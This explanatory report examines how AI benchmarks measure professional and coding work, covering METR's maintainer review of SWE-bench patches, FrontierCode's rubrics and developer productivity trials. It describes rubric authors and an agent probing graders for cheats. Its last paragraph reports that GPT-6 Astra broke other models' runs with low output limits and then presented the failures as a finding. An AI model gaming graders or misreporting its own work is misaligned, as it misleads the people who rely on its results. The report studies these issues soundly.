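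Benchmarks also neglect the architecture and engineering family. Wang and colleagues classify 71% of its work as digital, yet it accounts for only 0.7% of the benchmark examples. In Mercor's map, 19 of the family's 56 occupations have at least one covered task.

Some benchmarks, such as EngiBench and the ERI benchmark, use written engineering problems. These can test whether a model knows how to calculate the bending of a beam. But a written problem normally supplies the loads, the dimensions and the material. A structural engineer has to find them in drawings, site surveys and building codes, produce a model that the contractor's software can open, and revise it when the architect moves a wall. GPT-5 already scores close to the maximum on ERI, so ERI is of little use for measuring stronger models, but that score is not enough evidence to trust GPT-5 to approve a bridge design.

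*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an engineer's working conditions. It covers 55 fields and requires the software that an expert would use. For example, turning a two-dimensional blueprint into a 3D model requires SolidWorks or Rhino instead of AutoCAD. The agent works on a virtual machine with the programs installed. It can read a folder of input files and save its work in an output folder, but it cannot see the folder that holds the expert's reference result. A grading program then compares the agent's files with the reference, or checks them against a rubric, and gives a mark between 0 and 1.

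One of their examples is to rebuild an existing computer game in the program RPGMaker. The grader runs both versions with the same sequence of user actions and compares the maps, the characters' attributes and the state of events. For a machine part, a similar grader could compare the part's volume and the position of every hole, within a tolerance.

A result can be checked objectively when a correct answer already exists. Sun and colleagues reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively. In mechanical engineering, the same rule would allow "Rebuild this bracket from its drawing" and exclude "Design a better bracket". A simulation could allow slightly more tasks by testing whether a new, lighter bracket carries a stated load. It would not detect that the bracket is awkward to manufacture unless the test covered that.

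Their way of building tasks with practitioners is worth copying. More than 250 experts took part, submitting projects they had already finished, many of which had taken days or weeks. Reviewers accepted each proposal, rejected it or sent it back for changes. Engineers turned the accepted proposals into runnable tasks and tried them out. Finally, other experts checked that the reference was correct, that the agent had enough information, and that the grader was neither too strict nor too lenient. At the time of the paper, 323 of the 1,490 tasks were still waiting for that last check.

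### Benchmarks of whole professional tasks

GDPval, from OpenAI, is the best-known attempt to test professional work across many occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, compare it with APEX-Agents and with the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
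| Content | Mostly research and writing | Design, video and other multimedia | Banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Source | Experts devised them | Freelancers had sold the work to clients | Experts devised them to be hard for models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Files supplied | Only those the task needs | Only those the task needs | Many irrelevant ones too |
| Grading | Experts compare with human work | Experts compare with human work | A model checks a rubric |

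None of the three benchmarks is the most realistic in every respect. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects, but only those a judge can assess by looking or listening. APEX-Agents has the messiest files, though its developers introduced the disorder themselves. In all three, the agent gets one set of instructions and never hears back from the client. About 5% of GDPval's tasks also assume a date that has passed. One asks for a forecast of the energy market for the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

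A realistic task can also be a poor test if agents lack the right tools or enough time. The Remote Labor Index includes work that people would do in Photoshop or Fusion 360, a program for designing parts. One of its original harnesses ran on Linux, where neither program works, so agents had to use free substitutes. They also had one hour for projects that took freelancers 29 hours on average. The benchmark's developers later added software and extended the time limit, but the early scores are poor evidence of how agents perform with proper tools and enough time.

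The top score on GDPval in February 2026 was 74%, counting ties with the human expert. Mercor now lists five models that score between 78.6% and 86.0% on the public tasks, but only 57.8% to 65.3% on its own extended version. Claude Fable 5 scores lowest of the five on the public tasks and highest on the extended version, and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.2. Developers may have tuned some models to the public tasks, but Mercor's additional tasks may instead require different abilities. The other four models are also within 1.5 points of each other on the public tasks, so their order there means little.

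Scores on Agents' Last Exam have risen fast. In July 2026 the best system completed 26.2% of the tasks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). On version 1.1, which has 122 public tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra is only four tasks. The new version may be easier or harder, so the increase since July is not a clean measure of progress.

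Readers also need to check whether a score counts only completed tasks or includes partial marks. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* records a score of 75.8% from Google DeepMind's own test in November 2026, which is an average of partial marks. Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, but it fully completed fewer than half the tasks.

Brand and Burnham expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as they improve on benchmarks of this kind. They don't think a high score would show that an AI system could take over a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and separated from the rest of the business. If agents did all such tasks well, professionals would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

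### Realism against scale

Realistic benchmarks tend to be small. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 46 tasks in 21 categories, including chip design and robotics. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests tax work with 50 assignments and 1,789 files, about 36 per assignment. *Agents' Last Exam* has 122 public tasks, about two for each of its 55 fields. A score of 45.9% on 122 tasks has a margin of error of nearly 9 points, and two tasks are too few to judge an agent's skill in any field. Covering many fields helps support claims about professional work in general, but an architect would learn more from 50 architectural tasks.

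Grading is also expensive. GDPval's original method needs at least two expert judges for each comparison, so one run of its 220 public tasks takes at least 440 judgements per model. A rubric that a program or a model can apply is cheaper, but somebody has to write one for each task, and it will miss strengths or flaws its author didn't expect.

Rubrics for long tasks often have a strict pass mark. DAYJOB and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* both set it at 95%. The best model on Surge AI's tax assignments, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, which sounds hopeless. But if a rubric had 20 equal criteria and a model met each one 80% of the time, independently, it would pass only about 7% of attempts. The low pass rate could therefore belong to a model that gets most things right. Whether such work is useful depends on the field, since an accountant may be able to correct a nearly complete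 return quickly, but only after finding the error. (Surge AI sells data and evaluations to AI companies, so a benchmark that the best models fail is good advertising.)

One compromise is to make existing tasks more realistic. *RealSWE* and the JetBrains experiment keep the original code and tests and change only how the user asks. This costs much less than commissioning new tasks and still leaves hundreds of items. However, it cannot add kinds of work that the original benchmark lacks, such as design, and it keeps any faulty tests.

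### The case for artificial tests

Researchers can learn things from an artificial test of one skill that they can't learn from realistic work. Kim and colleagues found out which details in a request matter by giving models the same task many times with different details, which no real user would do. They could not have learned this from real sessions, because users who explain themselves well may also have different problems and code from users who don't.

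Artificial tests are also better for covering rare events. If 1 in 5,000 requests could lead an agent to delete a company's data, a benchmark that matched ordinary work would probably contain no such request. Slinko and colleagues recommend a separate set of items for rare but serious cases, with its own score. Short artificial items are also cheap enough to produce by the thousand, which keeps the margin of error small.

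Khial objects to a SWE-Marathon task in which an agent must write a C compiler in Rust, because he sees no economic value in it. Few companies need another C compiler, but the task has a precise specification, is easy to test thoroughly, and shows whether an agent can keep a large program consistent over many hours. Burnham (2026), in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, likewise holds that a good benchmark measures more than whether AI can do one specific task. Khial's objection would be right if somebody used the score as evidence that agents are ready for ordinary company projects.

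The two kinds of test work well together. Suppose an agent fails 30% of a team's library upgrades. Each upgrade involves reading release notes, finding every use of the old functions, changing them and running the tests, so the failure rate alone doesn't show what went wrong. The team could write 200 small tasks in which one function has a new name, and another 200 in which a function keeps its name but behaves differently. If the agent passes nearly all of the first set but only half of the second, the team can let it handle renamed functions and have an engineer check the release notes for changes in behaviour.

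## Comparing the automatic grade with expert review

Most coding benchmarks use tests to decide whether a change succeeds, even when the tasks closely resemble an engineer's work, but in a real project a maintainer decides. To find out how far the two judgments differ, an evaluator can ask maintainers to review changes that passed the tests. The reviewers should not know who wrote each change, and the set should include human-written changes that already met the project's standard.

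Hiding the author matters because many reviewers treat AI-written code differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed a project's automated checks. For all eight kinds of change in the survey, more respondents marked the AI-written version down than up. The difference was largest for refactoring, with 146 marking it down and 21 up. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents were also more likely to withhold approval from a change they were still unsure about if it was AI-written, although their technical reasons for stopping a review were much the same for AI-written and human-written changes. Both surveys report what people think they would do, but *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found real cases in which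 maintainers closed a pull request and gave no reason except that it looked AI-generated. Such rejections are relevant to whether projects will accept AI contributions, but not to the quality of the code.

The human changes show how often the reviewers reject good work. Without them, an evaluator would blame the model for every rejection. Recent "human" changes need checking too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) removed 1,044 pull requests from the human half of a dataset after finding that bots or AI agents had created them.

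### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR published a check of this kind on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Those three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

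METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being ready to merge. They also reviewed 47 gold patches. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. Each maintainer saw the same issue several times with different patches, so METR checked whether repetition made them harsher or more lenient, and found no sign of either.

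The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although the projects had merged all of them. On average, they rated the gold patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. Much of the disagreement seems to be about final details.

Because of this, METR reports acceptance relative to the human baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share of the model's patches accepted / share of gold patches accepted

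If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted acceptance is 0.34/0.68 = 50%. The adjustment doesn't change test scores, since all the gold patches pass the tests.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than their raw acceptance. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. So the maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the patches that passed, or nearly six in ten relative to human work. METR's summary, that roughly half of them would not be merged even after the adjustment, is a little harsher than these averages.

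The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. The 68% baseline also comes from only 47 gold patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's standard error leaves out. If the true baseline were 55%, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. The gap is real at any of these baselines, but its size is much less certain than the figure of 24.2 points implies.

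METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. When it checked 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, it found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue. But METR did not choose those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found many items in the same benchmark whose tests reject correct solutions. If maintainers would have accepted a tenth of all the failed patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 18.

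### Why the maintainers rejected patches that passed

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed a meaningful share of the rejections to basic functional errors. These are ordinary false positives that better tests could have caught. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul draws the same conclusion in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), and also argues that style is a matter of the maintainer's opinion. That is partly true, but the human baseline already allows for fussy reviewers, so fussiness would explain the remaining gap only if maintainers were fussier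 about the style that models tend to use.

The reasons patches fell short also varied by model. Of the 95 issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passing patches for 51, Opus 4 for 60 and Sonnet 4.5 for 63. Maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's work than of 3.7 Sonnet's, even though Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more issues. Many patches that would have failed the tests before Opus 4 now passed, but their quality wasn't good enough. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved quality, an improvement the tests barely detected. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Opus 4 but was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

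### Is the gap widening?

METR also found that test scores rose faster than adjusted acceptance, by 9.6 percentage points a year. If that continued, test scores would become a steadily worse guide to acceptance. The standard error is 5.5 points, however, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. The estimate also depends heavily on which results METR includes:

| Results included | Average gap (standard error) | Yearly widening (standard error) |
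| --- | --- | --- |
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that were the best at their release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn issues | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx issues | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest issues | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but METR calls the evidence that it is widening weak. Without GPT-5, the estimated widening falls by more than half and could easily be due to chance. For scikit-learn, the gap narrows instead.

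Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post, goes further and argues that acceptance had not risen at all since early 2025. The post hides one model at a time, fits a line to the other four, and measures how badly the line predicts the hidden one. A flat line had a mean squared error of 0.0100 (a typical miss of 10 points), compared with 0.0129 (about 11 points) for METR's upward slope and 0.0117 for a single step up. But sampling alone gives each model's adjusted acceptance a standard error of around 6 points, which makes a slope fitted to four models so unreliable that a flat line can easily predict better even when there is a real rise. The post's conclusion that models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year" is therefore far too strong. Five models, of different sizes and from two companies, can't show whether acceptance was rising quickly,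 slowly or not at all.

METR's most quoted comparison uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Nearly all the issues were estimated to take either under 15 minutes or 15 minutes to an hour, and METR treats every issue in a band as equally long (√(15 × 60) = 30 minutes for the longer band). The sevenfold difference is approximate because the curve is fitted to very few distinct lengths.

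According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, thinks even a tenfold gap would close quickly because capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, a sevenfold gap, or 2.8 doublings, would take 8 to 17 months to close. But this assumes that the time horizon based on maintainers' judgments doubles as fast as the one based on tests, and METR's data are too noisy to show that it does.

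### What the study leaves open

Each model had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable patches, and thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. A patch counts as rejected whether it needs one function renamed or has to be started over.

Other conditions could have biased the result in either direction. The maintainers had no automated checks to run, though they knew the patches had passed tests. METR asked them to ignore the usual requirement to include new tests, which favoured the models. But maintainers may have recognised some gold patches from their own project's history, which would raise the human baseline. They may also have noticed habits typical of AI-written code and judged it more harshly. No one has measured how often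 two maintainers agree on the same patch in this sample, because the two from scikit-learn divided the work between them. The 68% could reflect disagreement between maintainers, or changes in a project's standards since the original merge.

The models METR tested are also old. On the leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that tests models, Claude Opus 5 passes at least 90% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at every difficulty level. We can't assume METR's acceptance rates apply to such a model. Its patches may be much better, or it may pass nearly all the tests while still writing code that maintainers wouldn't accept.

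Merge rates from real projects are more recent and more plentiful, but a merge on GitHub is weaker evidence of quality than an acceptance in METR's study, where somebody had to read the code. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes, far more than METR's maintainers accepted. A developer had often chosen to submit these changes and could revise them after review. Many of the merged changes added new Pylint warnings, and some added security warnings that nobody visibly discussed. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of agents' changes meant to speed up code and 65% of people's. Half of the agents' merged changes went in within about two minutes, which leaves little time for careful review.

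### Writing the maintainers' standards into the grader

Paying maintainers to read every patch is slow and would have to be repeated for each new model. In FrontierCode, maintainers write down their standards once, and software can then apply them to any number of solutions. For the first version, Lu and colleagues worked with more than 20 maintainers, who drew tasks from 36 projects and spent over 40 hours on each. The prompts include the project's rules on testing, formatting and style, which METR's models had to infer.

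Blockers, the criteria a solution must meet to score anything, aren't limited to correct behaviour. A maintainer can also make it a blocker that a change runs fast enough or leaves unrelated files alone. The grader applies the criteria in six ways:

| Method | What the grader does | What it is meant to catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden tests | Runs the maintainer's tests on the new code | Changes that don't solve the problem |
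| Project commands | Runs the project's build, formatting and regression checks | Changes that break something or ignore the formatting rules |
| The agent's tests on the unfixed code | Runs them and requires them to fail | Tests that would never have found the bug |
| Scope limits | Checks which files changed, how much, and sometimes which part of a file | Needless rewriting |
| Adapted tests | Has a model adjust the tests or the code so that names and wording match | Correct solutions that rigid tests would reject |
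| Model review | Has a model score the change against a written standard | Unreadable code or a poor fit with the project |

The check on the agent's own tests is clever because it needs no human judgement. For SWE-bench's Django issue, a useful test would submit a username that ends in a line break and expect Django to reject it. This test fails on the unfixed code, as it should. A test that submits an ordinary username passes both before and after the fix, so it can't catch the bug. A test that always fails would get through this check, so the grader also needs to confirm that the agent's tests pass on the repaired code.

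Adapted tests address the fault that OpenAI found in the pylint item, where the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation` that the issue never mentioned. A tool called mutagent uses a language model to change the name in the tests to whatever the solution used before the tests run. This should reduce false negatives, but a model that rewrites a test could also weaken it and let a wrong solution through. Lu and colleagues give no separate error rate for the method.

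### The LOG_WARNING task

One published task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The agent had to create one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the project. The function had to add the prefix "warning:" and send the message to standard error (the channel programs use to report problems), whether or not the user had asked for detailed output.

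The maintainer wanted every line of a multi-line warning to go through `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to standard error. A user would see the same text either way, so no test of the program's output could tell the two versions apart. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8's solution scored zero.

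The maintainer has a good case. The task was meant to put all warnings under the control of one function, and Opus 4.8's version only partly did that. Still, a reviewer could explain the problem in one sentence, and the model could probably fix it in a minute. Few maintainers would treat this change like one that didn't work, but FrontierCode gives both the same score.

### Trying to fool the rubric

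Before a task enters FrontierCode, its author tries to make the grader give a wrong result. The author first looks for an incomplete solution that passes, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then writes a correct solution that differs from the official one to see if the grader rejects it. Cognition's agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat. An outside auditor would make much the same checks, but here they happen before anyone publishes a score.

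Criteria that need a model's judgement are harder to check, since a solution can be partly good. The author therefore writes four solutions of different quality and confirms that their rubric scores are spread between 0 and 100%. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task, and researchers also try to solve a random selection of tasks themselves.

Lu and colleagues report that all this gives FrontierCode an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere in the same post the 81% refers to all grading errors, which would include false negatives. They base the figure on an analysis of agents' attempts but don't say how many they examined or who decided which verdicts were wrong. More importantly, they don't report an experiment like METR's, where maintainers review a sample of solutions blind to see whether they would merge the ones that passed.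 The rubrics were built carefully and probably capture something maintainers care about, but the claim that maintainers would approve any passing change is still untested.

### Version 2.0 and the latest scores

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It draws on 55% more projects and adds security patches and performance work. Compared with version 1.1, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, in codebases that are 25% larger.

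The new version also gives more weight to thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't state but a careful engineer would infer. For example, the prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part nearby. The Django username issue would suit such a criterion, because the faulty pattern appeared in two places. These criteria make the tasks more realistic, but they also make it harder to tell fair unstated requirements from unfair ones. OpenAI counted hidden requirements in SWE-Bench Pro as faults when nobody could reasonably infer them. Only the maintainers and reviewers who see FrontierCode's tasks can judge whether an engineer could infer its unstated requirements.

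The eight models in Cognition's comparison scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1. Their scores now span 28 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead at 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. That is 3.6 points above Cognition's result for Opus 5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance on a benchmark of about 100 tasks.

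Other developers are trying the same idea. Senior SWE-Bench reports a "tasteful solve rate", and in July Snorkel AI (2026) announced a three-way tie at 34.7% between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model solved 33 tasks to the required standard, but they had only 13 of these in common and together solved 55 different tasks. With one attempt per task, chance probably explains some of the differences, but a team still couldn't treat the three models as interchangeable.

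### Whose standard, and who can check it?

In FrontierCode, "mergeable" means mergeable in the view of the maintainer who wrote the rubric, and METR's 68% suggests that such judgments can vary considerably. Grading with a written rubric gives the same solution nearly the same mark every time, but the marks may be consistently lower or higher than the project's other maintainers would give. Using many projects helps because one author's odd preference affects only a few tasks.

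Standards also differ between projects. METR's average gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, so a single average would mislead the maintainers of either. Some projects have rules about AI-written contributions, and *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* includes maintainers who refuse to review them. METR warns that standards may also shift as agents write and review more of the code. A company with a private codebase may care less about a tidy history and more about whether a change is safe to release, so it would need to compare FrontierCode's criteria with its own reviewers' reasons for rejecting work.

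The automatic grade is hard to compare with expert review because FrontierCode's tasks are private. Keeping them private protects against contamination, but outsiders can't audit the rubrics the way they audited the tests in SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode scores, but it takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check. According to Epoch AI, version 1.1 allows ordinary internet use but gives zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution.

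Cognition also sells a coding agent and trains its own models. In September 2026 it launched its SWE-2 model, and the announcement, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), opened by advertising a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost. Nearly seven weeks later, SWE-2 scored only 23.9% on Cognition's new version of the benchmark, a result that a company rigging its benchmark would be very unlikely to publish.

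SWE-2's fall probably doesn't mean that Cognition had tuned it to the older tasks, because Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition built SWE-2, fell by about as much. Kimi K3 scored 44.2% on version 1.1 and 17.7% on version 2.0, and Cognition's training added 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. A subtler bias could still affect both versions, because Cognition decides what good code looks like both when it trains the model and when it approves the rubrics.

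Cognition could let outsiders test for this without publishing any tasks. Maintainers who did not help write the rubrics could review a few hundred solutions under a confidentiality agreement. Some of the solutions would have passed, and others would have failed only on a point of style or scope. Changes written by humans would be mixed in, and the reviewers would not be told who or what wrote each one.

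## Testing whether higher scores bring engineering value

A change that passes a maintainer's review can still take a team more time than it saves. Suppose an agent saves an engineer ten hours of writing code. A colleague spends four hours reviewing the change, the engineer spends three repairing it, and over the next year the team spends five working around its awkward design. The team has lost two hours. Engineering value is what remains after subtracting all this extra work. The hardest thing to check about a benchmark is whether models with higher scores bring more of this value.

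One difficulty is that nobody agrees on how to measure value.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per task | The engineer's effort | It ignores quality, and is hard to record when an engineer runs several agents at once |
| Lines, commits or pull requests | Visible output | People can write longer code or split the same work into more pieces |
| Defects | Harm to users and time spent on repairs | Many appear months later, and a product with few users reveals fewer of them |
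| Upkeep | How hard the code is to change later | It is difficult to trace extra hours back to one earlier change |
| Revenue | What the business wants | Prices, marketing and competitors affect it too |

The most important measures also take the longest to collect. Chandra, writing in Communications of the ACM, calls real users' experience of a product the ultimate measure of success, but notes that it is delayed and that collecting it inconveniences those users. A team that waited a year to measure maintenance work would probably be evaluating a model that its developer had already replaced.

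A model's value also depends on the team using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which less experienced workers tended to gain more from AI tools. The same model could greatly help someone starting a small project and hinder someone who has maintained a large one for years.

### What each kind of study can show

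| Design | What it compares | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial with a set task | People doing the same exercise with and without AI | The exercise may be unlike real work |
| Trial that randomises real tasks | A developer's own tasks with and without AI | Developers may hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI |
| Trial that randomises developers | People who use AI for all their tasks and people who use it for none | Enthusiasts may refuse to take part, and small effects are harder to detect |
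| Staggered rollout | Teams that already have the tool and teams still waiting for it | The teams might have diverged anyway |
| Usage logs | Work before and after adoption, or heavy and light users | Heavy users may differ in skill or in the work they do |
| Survey | People's own estimates | People can be badly wrong about their own speed |

In a staggered rollout, the estimated effect of a tool is the improvement of a team that has it minus the improvement of a team still waiting for it. If one team gets the tool in March and goes from 20 to 26 merged changes a week, while a team that must wait until June goes from 18 to 20, the estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 changes a week. This estimate is right only if both teams would have improved by the same amount without the tool.

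In some trials, AI has made programmers much faster at set tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, as quickly as possible. Becker and colleagues cite a 56% speedup from GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that suggests code, but object that the exercise was very basic and probably resembled a lot of the model's training data. They also cite a 2024 company trial, co-authored by Chandra, in which AI made engineers 21% faster at a set task.

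Field experiments measure everyday work rather than an exercise. Becker and colleagues cite two randomised trials at companies and one natural experiment, which found increases in output of 14% to 51%. One trial counted lines of code, the other counted pull requests, and the natural experiment counted commits, the batches of changes that programmers save to a project. All three counts can rise without anyone getting more done, so these studies are good evidence that AI changed how people worked but weaker evidence that it made them more productive.

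Logs and surveys can cover far more work than a trial. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a study in which Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers, conducted 53 interviews and analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code. Staff reported a 50% gain in productivity, and Anthropic said that pull requests per engineer had also risen. But the staff estimated the 50% gain themselves, and they were judging their employer's product.

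### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted an outcome measure that wordier code or smaller pull requests couldn't inflate. They recruited 16 experienced developers and asked them to list real tasks from open-source projects they regularly worked on. The developers had an average of five years' experience with these projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for that task.

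With AI allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they reported how long they worked on each task, including any revisions after review. The effect is

S = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative S means AI saves time. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. S was +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%), so they were slower when they could use AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and Becker and colleagues adjusted for this.

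The average forecast, from developers and outside experts alike, was a large speedup. A task that takes two hours without AI shows how far off the estimates were:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a two-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists, in advance | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% | 74 minutes |
| The developers, in advance | −24% | 91 minutes |
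| The developers, afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| The trial | +19% | 143 minutes |

Even after many hours with the tools, the developers thought AI had saved them time. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6), so they misjudged the effect of AI in particular. This is a serious problem for surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. Anthropic's engineers may well have become faster, but their own estimate of 50% is poor evidence of how much.

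Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. Developers slowed down more on tasks they were more familiar with, but with only 246 tasks, comparisons between subgroups are suggestive at most.

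The trial also showed that counting lines of code can mislead. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines relative to the forecast length of the tasks, but the work took 19% longer. A company that measured productivity by lines of code would have reported a large gain despite the slowdown.

The 19% slowdown can't be generalized to other settings. It comes from 16 people working on mature projects with models from early 2025, and Becker and colleagues say that it is consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial also left out reviewers' time and any upkeep after the merge, which are part of engineering value. But it does show that a benchmark score can be a very poor forecast of how AI affects developers' speed. According to METR, the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. A manager who inferred from those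 scores that AI would speed up expert maintainers would have been wrong, since AI slowed them down in the trial.

### The 2026 update

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more than 800 tasks. It includes ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include the possibility that AI slowed the developers down.

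METR does not trust these estimates, mainly because many developers now dislike working without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without it.

A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks that suit AI best. For example, a hypothetical developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, so her true saving is 7 + 36 = 43 hours out of 200, or 21.5%. If she submits only the first 70 tasks, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 5%.

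Time has become harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. If so, the trial was comparing different work. In the 2025 trial, quality had looked similar with and without AI.

METR thinks that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, tries to account for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speedup of about 20%. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure and doesn't offer it as a best guess. An average slowdown now seems unlikely for these developers,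 but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

### The newest models at real work

Companies have since replaced the models in both experiments. Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work, but it measured whether the results were good enough, not how much time the models saved. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

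In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to a member of staff. They still count this as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work if a person had submitted it. The score also does not mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing these jobs, since the criteria they met may be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which would have misled a colleague who read only the conclusions.

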